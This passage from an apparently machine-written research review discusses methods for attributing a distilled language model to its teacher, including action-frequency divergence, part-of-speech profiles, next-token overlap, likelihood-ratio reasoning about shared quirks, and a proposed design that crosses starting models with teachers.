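| Whole sequence of tool calls | +0.23 | +0.20 |
| Wording | +1.36 | +0.81 |

The last two rows show why the comparison with R1 is necessary. A student that learns to do a task well will come to resemble any model that does it well. Someone who measured only the similarity to Claude would have attributed all of the 0.23 to the teacher, although the student moved nearly as far towards R1, which it had never learned from.

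The average of the three scores separates Claude, the teacher, from R1 by 0.18, but this is partly because the student moved away from R1. On optional tools, the student moved only 0.05 towards Claude. Training on a different teacher's records might also have moved it away from R1, so that part of the result isn't specific to Claude. Training a second copy of the student on R1's records would show whether the pattern reverses.

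Oderinwale (2026), in *Agent trajectories as programs*, studied a released student, SWE-agent-LM-32B. It is a Qwen2.5-32B model that learned programming from records of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at work. Oderinwale sorted the steps that ten programming agents took into a common set of actions and compared how often each agent used each action. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JSD(*p*, *q*) = *H*((*p* + *q*)/2) − (*H*(*p*) + *H*(*q*))/2,

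where *p* and *q* are the two agents' action frequencies and *H* is entropy, a measure of how evenly an agent spreads its steps over the possible actions. The divergence is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if the agents have no action in common.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its student had a divergence of 0.250, compared with 0.518 for models from the same family but different generations and 0.533 for one model running in two different harnesses (the programs around a model that give it tools and instructions). The teacher and student also shared their most distinctive habit, running a test straight after creating a file.

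The resemblance is probably inherited to some extent, but this is only one pair. Both models ran in the same harness, which evidently matters a great deal. Oderinwale also reports that models from similar periods tend to behave alike, and the comparison within families spans several generations. Most importantly, the ten agents don't include Qwen2.5-32B before its training on Claude's records, so we can't tell how much that training changed the student. The student also kept habits of its own, and was one of the two agents that a classifier could most easily identify from their actions.

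### Tracing a teacher from sentence structure

Comparing the text that two models write is a poor way to identify a student's teacher. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained copies of GPT-2 on the outputs of five larger models and tried to identify each student's teacher. Matching them by text similarity was barely better than guessing, and choosing the teacher that assigned the highest probability to the student's text was no more reliable.

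Wadhwa and colleagues had more success with sequences of four parts of speech, such as determiner, adjective, noun, verb. A classifier using the most common sequences identified the right teacher about 50–70% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 20% for guessing. Sentence structure may work better because it depends less on the subject of the text, which is the same for every model that answers a given question. They warn that teachers trained on the same data may have the same habits, which would make them hard to tell apart.

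Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, improved on this in September 2026. They count sequences of three to five parts of speech and average the counts over many answers to get a profile for each possible teacher. They then measure the distance *d* between the student's answer to each prompt and that profile. The score for a student *S* and a candidate teacher *T* is

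*Z*(*S*, *T*) = average over prompts of [*d*(*S*, *T*) − average *d*(other candidates, *T*)] / σ(*T*),

where σ(*T*) is the spread of the other candidates' distances from *T*. A low score means that the student is closer to *T* than the other candidates are. Subtracting their average distance serves the same purpose as centring a trait profile, because a candidate with a very ordinary style would otherwise seem close to everyone.

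Jang and colleagues applied this method to twelve public models that descend from students of DeepSeek-R1. Other developers had trained these students further, ten of the twelve by reinforcement learning or self-play without any more of R1's answers. The method picked R1 from ten candidates for all twelve models, on both mathematical prompts and ordinary conversation. It also correctly found that the two original Qwen models, before distillation, did not match R1. These results suggest that a teacher's style can persist through a good deal of further training.

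The twelve successes are not independent, since all the models descend from two students and have the same teacher. A more varied test used 38 new students, half trained on mathematics and half on conversation. They started from Gemma, Llama and Qwen models and learned from GPT-OSS-120B, Llama-3.3-70B or Qwen3-8B. The method traced 18 of the 19 mathematics students and 15 of the 19 conversation students to their teachers. When the researchers removed the true teacher from the list of candidates, the method never named a wrong teacher.

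This is good evidence that a teacher leaves a recognisable style in students with different starting weights. But the list of candidates limits what the method can find. Adding close relatives of the teacher to the list made it sharply harder to identify the exact teacher, and further fine-tuning on another source could hide an earlier teacher. Jang and colleagues say that a match should not be taken as conclusive evidence of how a developer trained a model, and that the lack of a match doesn't prove the developer never used the teacher's outputs.

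Sentence structure is also not a personality trait, so a student could copy how its teacher builds sentences and still be less cautious or less agreeable.

### Common data without common weights

In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) measured the similarity of 32 open models whose relationships were already known. They gave each model 250 unfinished sentences, such as "The capital of Burkina Faso is", and recorded the 20 tokens it considered most likely to come next. To compare two models, they divided the number of tokens on both lists by the number on either list for each sentence, then averaged the results. They then subtracted the similarity between the models' lists for different sentences, to remove overlap that comes from common words and shared vocabularies.

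| Relation between the models | Pairs | Similarity | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same training data, separate weights | 3 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuned model and its base model | 3 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Two sizes from one family | 36 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Successive generations from one developer | 30 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| No known relation | 418 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

Models trained separately on the same data were at least as similar as a fine-tuned model and its base. The three pairs in the top row are all Pythia models, which also share a developer and training method, so Wu and colleagues looked for other models trained on the same collection of text, the Pile. On the models' final outputs, Pythia had a similarity of 0.43 to GPT-NeoX-20B, 0.43 to the RWKV models, which have a different architecture, and 0.35 to models from another company, Cerebras, compared with 0.15 for unrelated models.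 Common data can evidently make two models look as if one were fine-tuned from the other. Even unrelated models have some similarity, which remains well above zero after the subtraction.

The study also includes students of DeepSeek-R1, and on this measure they mostly resemble their starting models. R1-Distill-Llama-8B had a similarity of 0.29 to its starting model, Llama-3.1-8B, and 0.32 to the assistant Meta made from the same weights. Its similarity to R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which had the same teacher but different starting weights, was 0.24, hardly more than its similarity of 0.23 to Ministral-8B, a model from a different developer.

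A model's next-token predictions mainly reflect its weights and pretraining data, while its sentence structure can reveal its teacher. Both results involve students of DeepSeek-R1, which suggests that no single measure of likeness can trace every kind of descent. Personality traits may follow either pattern, or the pattern may differ from trait to trait.

Wu and colleagues did find a small sign of the teacher's influence. They compared 13 models' most likely first tokens with those of DeepSeek-V3, a model from the same developer as R1. Llama-3.1-8B agreed with DeepSeek-V3 on 69% of the sentences, and R1-Distill-Llama-8B agreed on 79%. But the study didn't measure similarity to R1 itself, and it didn't include a copy of Llama trained on a different teacher's answers. R1's students as a group did not stand out from the other models (*p* = .13). Two Qwen3 models and InternLM, none of them students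 of R1, agreed with DeepSeek-V3 on 85–86% of the sentences, as often as any of the students did. Wu and colleagues attribute this to data that Chinese developers have in common.

### A search for lineage in how models represent truth

Models can also resemble each other internally. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) studied 14 small models from six families. For each of 33 kinds of fact, such as a person's mother tongue or a product's manufacturer, it found a direction in each model's activations that separates true statements from false ones. Directions in different networks can't be compared directly, so the study measured the angles between directions within each model and compared those angles across models. After correction for measurement error, the angles correlated at .80 on average between pairs of models.

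Before running the test, Vicidomini registered the hypothesis that models share this pattern because of distillation. Meta and Google had used larger teacher models to train the small Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 models in the study. If distillation were the cause, models trained without a teacher should fit the pattern less well. The hypothesis failed because two such models, TinyLlama-1.1B and OLMo-2-1B, ranked fifth and seventh of the 14 in average agreement with the others, above the Llama and Gemma models.

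Vicidomini compares TinyLlama with a similar Llama model and concludes that distillation left no measurable trace on this property. The test supports a narrower conclusion, that models can develop the common pattern without distillation. It couldn't detect whether a student is unusually close to its own teacher, because none of the teachers was among the 14 models. The average correlation was higher within families (.86) than between them (.79). Shared weights or data could explain the difference, since several of the pairs within families are versions of one Qwen or Gemma model.

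### How much a common quirk proves

The strength of the evidence depends on how common the likeness is among models that did not learn from the teacher. Bayes' rule expresses this as

new odds of descent = old odds × (share of the teacher's students with the quirk / share of unrelated models with the quirk).

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. Suppose one in ten models of a certain kind learned from a particular teacher, so the old odds are 1 to 9. The teacher has an unusual habit that appears in 60% of its students and 5% of unrelated models. The likelihood ratio is 0.60/0.05 = 12, so the new odds are 12 to 9. A model with the habit therefore has a 57% chance of being a student, up from 10%.

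Low neuroticism is far less informative, even though it is more common among the teacher's students than the odd habit is. If 98% of the students and 95% of unrelated models have it, the likelihood ratio is only 1.03 and the chance of descent remains about 10%. Most traits that two assistants share are similarly common among unrelated models, which is why a high correlation between uncentred profiles is such weak evidence of descent.

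The absence of a quirk is also evidence, though usually weaker than its presence. A student lacks the quirk 40% of the time and an unrelated model lacks it 95% of the time, so a model without it has about a 4% chance of being a student.

These results depend on which models count as unrelated. If the suspected model trained on much the same data as the teacher, it should be compared with other models trained on that data. If 40% of those have the habit, the likelihood ratio falls from 12 to 1.5 and the chance of descent rises only to 14%. An investigator who used the 5% rate from a broad collection of models would greatly overstate the evidence.

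A second habit with the same percentages would raise the chance from 57% to 94%, provided the two habits occur independently of each other, both among students and among unrelated models. If they always occur together, the chance stays at 57%. Traits that rise and fall together, such as agreeableness and caring about the user, therefore can't count as separate clues.

A match is also stronger evidence if the investigator chose the quirk in advance. If a teacher has 20 independent quirks, each found in 5% of unrelated models, an unrelated model has a 64% chance of having at least one of them. Someone who searches a long list of traits and reports only the most striking match will therefore find one for most models. No one has established how many models with no connection to Claude write exclamations like Kimi K2's.

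Formal tests don't remove this problem. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for finding the models from which another was made by fine-tuning or similar changes. The test checks whether all the candidates are equally close to the model being traced. If they aren't, it moves the closest one to a list of suspected ancestors and repeats the check on the rest. In trials with two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the list included both ancestors 96% of the time and contained 2.1 models on average.

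Qiu and colleagues guarantee that the list will seldom omit a true ancestor, but not that every model on it is one. A candidate trained on the same data could be significantly closer than the rest without being an ancestor, and with enough prompts even a small difference in closeness becomes significant. The test also doesn't cover distillation, in which the student may share no weights with its teacher.

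A match from Jang and colleagues' method can leave considerable doubt about descent, even though the method named no wrong teacher for any of the 19 conversation students. That result is compatible with a true rate of wrong matches of up to about 15%. The method recognised the right teacher for 79% of the students, so if the rate of wrong matches were 15%, a match would raise the chance of descent from 10% to only about 37%. Testing more students without a teacher among the candidates would narrow the range of plausible rates.

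### Crossing starting models with teachers

The most convincing way to separate these causes is to train copies of several starting models on several teachers' answers to the same prompts and measure a full trait profile in every student. Earlier experiments that swapped teachers did part of this for a few traits. Jang and colleagues combined several starting models with three teachers, but measured sentence structure rather than personality traits.

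A student's score on a trait then has five parts:

score = overall average + effect of the starting model + effect of the teacher + effect of the particular combination + random variation.

Here are invented scores for caution, on a scale from 0 to 100, with random variation and combination effects left out for simplicity.

| Starting model | Teacher A | Teacher B | Teacher C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
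| X | 62 | 54 | 49 | 55 |
| Y | 52 | 44 | 39 | 45 |
| Z | 57 | 49 | 44 | 50 |
| Average | 57 | 49 | 44 | 50 |

Starting from X raises caution by 5 points compared with the average, and learning from teacher A raises it by 7. Someone who saw only the student of A that started from Y (52) and the student of B that started from X (54) would think them closely related, though they share neither a teacher nor a starting model. The full table prevents this mistake by showing each teacher's students across all the starting models.

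Students of the same teacher should resemble each other and also differ from other students in the way their teacher differs from the other teachers. Suppose teachers A, B and C score 80, 60 and 55, which is 15 above, 5 below and 10 below their average, and their effects on their students' scores are +7, −1 and −6. A line fitted to these effects against the teachers' differences from their average has a slope of about 0.49, so the students acquired roughly half of the difference between their teachers.

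Three teachers are too few to rule out chance. To test the match between teachers and students, a researcher can reassign the teachers' profiles among the groups of students in every possible way and check how often the match is as good as the real one. Each teacher's profile should be moved as a whole, because its traits aren't independent. Three teachers allow only six assignments, so even a perfect result would occur by chance one time in six. The smallest possible *p*-value is .04 with four teachers, which allow 24 assignments, and .008 with five.

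An experiment with four starting models, four teachers and three training runs for each combination would produce 48 students. The repeated runs let the researcher separate random variation from the effects of particular combinations. For example, a student might learn more from a teacher made by its own developer.

This design controls for most of the rival causes. All copies of a starting model share the same initial weights and pretraining data, so these can't explain differences between students of different teachers. Aims shared by all the teachers' developers and the general effects of fine-tuning influence every student, so they show up in the overall average. The test itself could still be a cause, so the profile should include blind human ratings of ordinary conversations as well as questionnaire scores.

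Released models already fill one column of such a table, with one teacher and several starting models. DeepSeek trained several Qwen and Llama models on R1's answers and published them, and most of the starting models are public too. Yang and colleagues couldn't use these students because the students fail too many tool-use tasks, but rating their traits in ordinary conversation wouldn't require tool use.

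A researcher could measure the traits of R1, R1-Distill-Llama-8B and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, along with the assistants that Meta and Alibaba made from the same starting models. These assistants make a better comparison than the base models because training a base model to act as an assistant changes its traits a good deal by itself. If R1 passed on its traits, each student should differ from the corresponding assistant in the direction of R1. The student-minus-assistant and R1-minus-assistant differences need separate test runs of the assistant so that they don't contain the same errors.

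Even a clear result would be ambiguous, because all these students learned from long, step-by-step reasoning, which might make any model more careful or less chatty, whichever model wrote it. Comparing them with students of other reasoning models would help. Jang and colleagues collected 13 public training histories involving five teachers, but the developers used different prompts as well as different teachers, so the two effects are hard to separate. Training new copies of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on another reasoning model's answers to the same prompts would avoid this problem.
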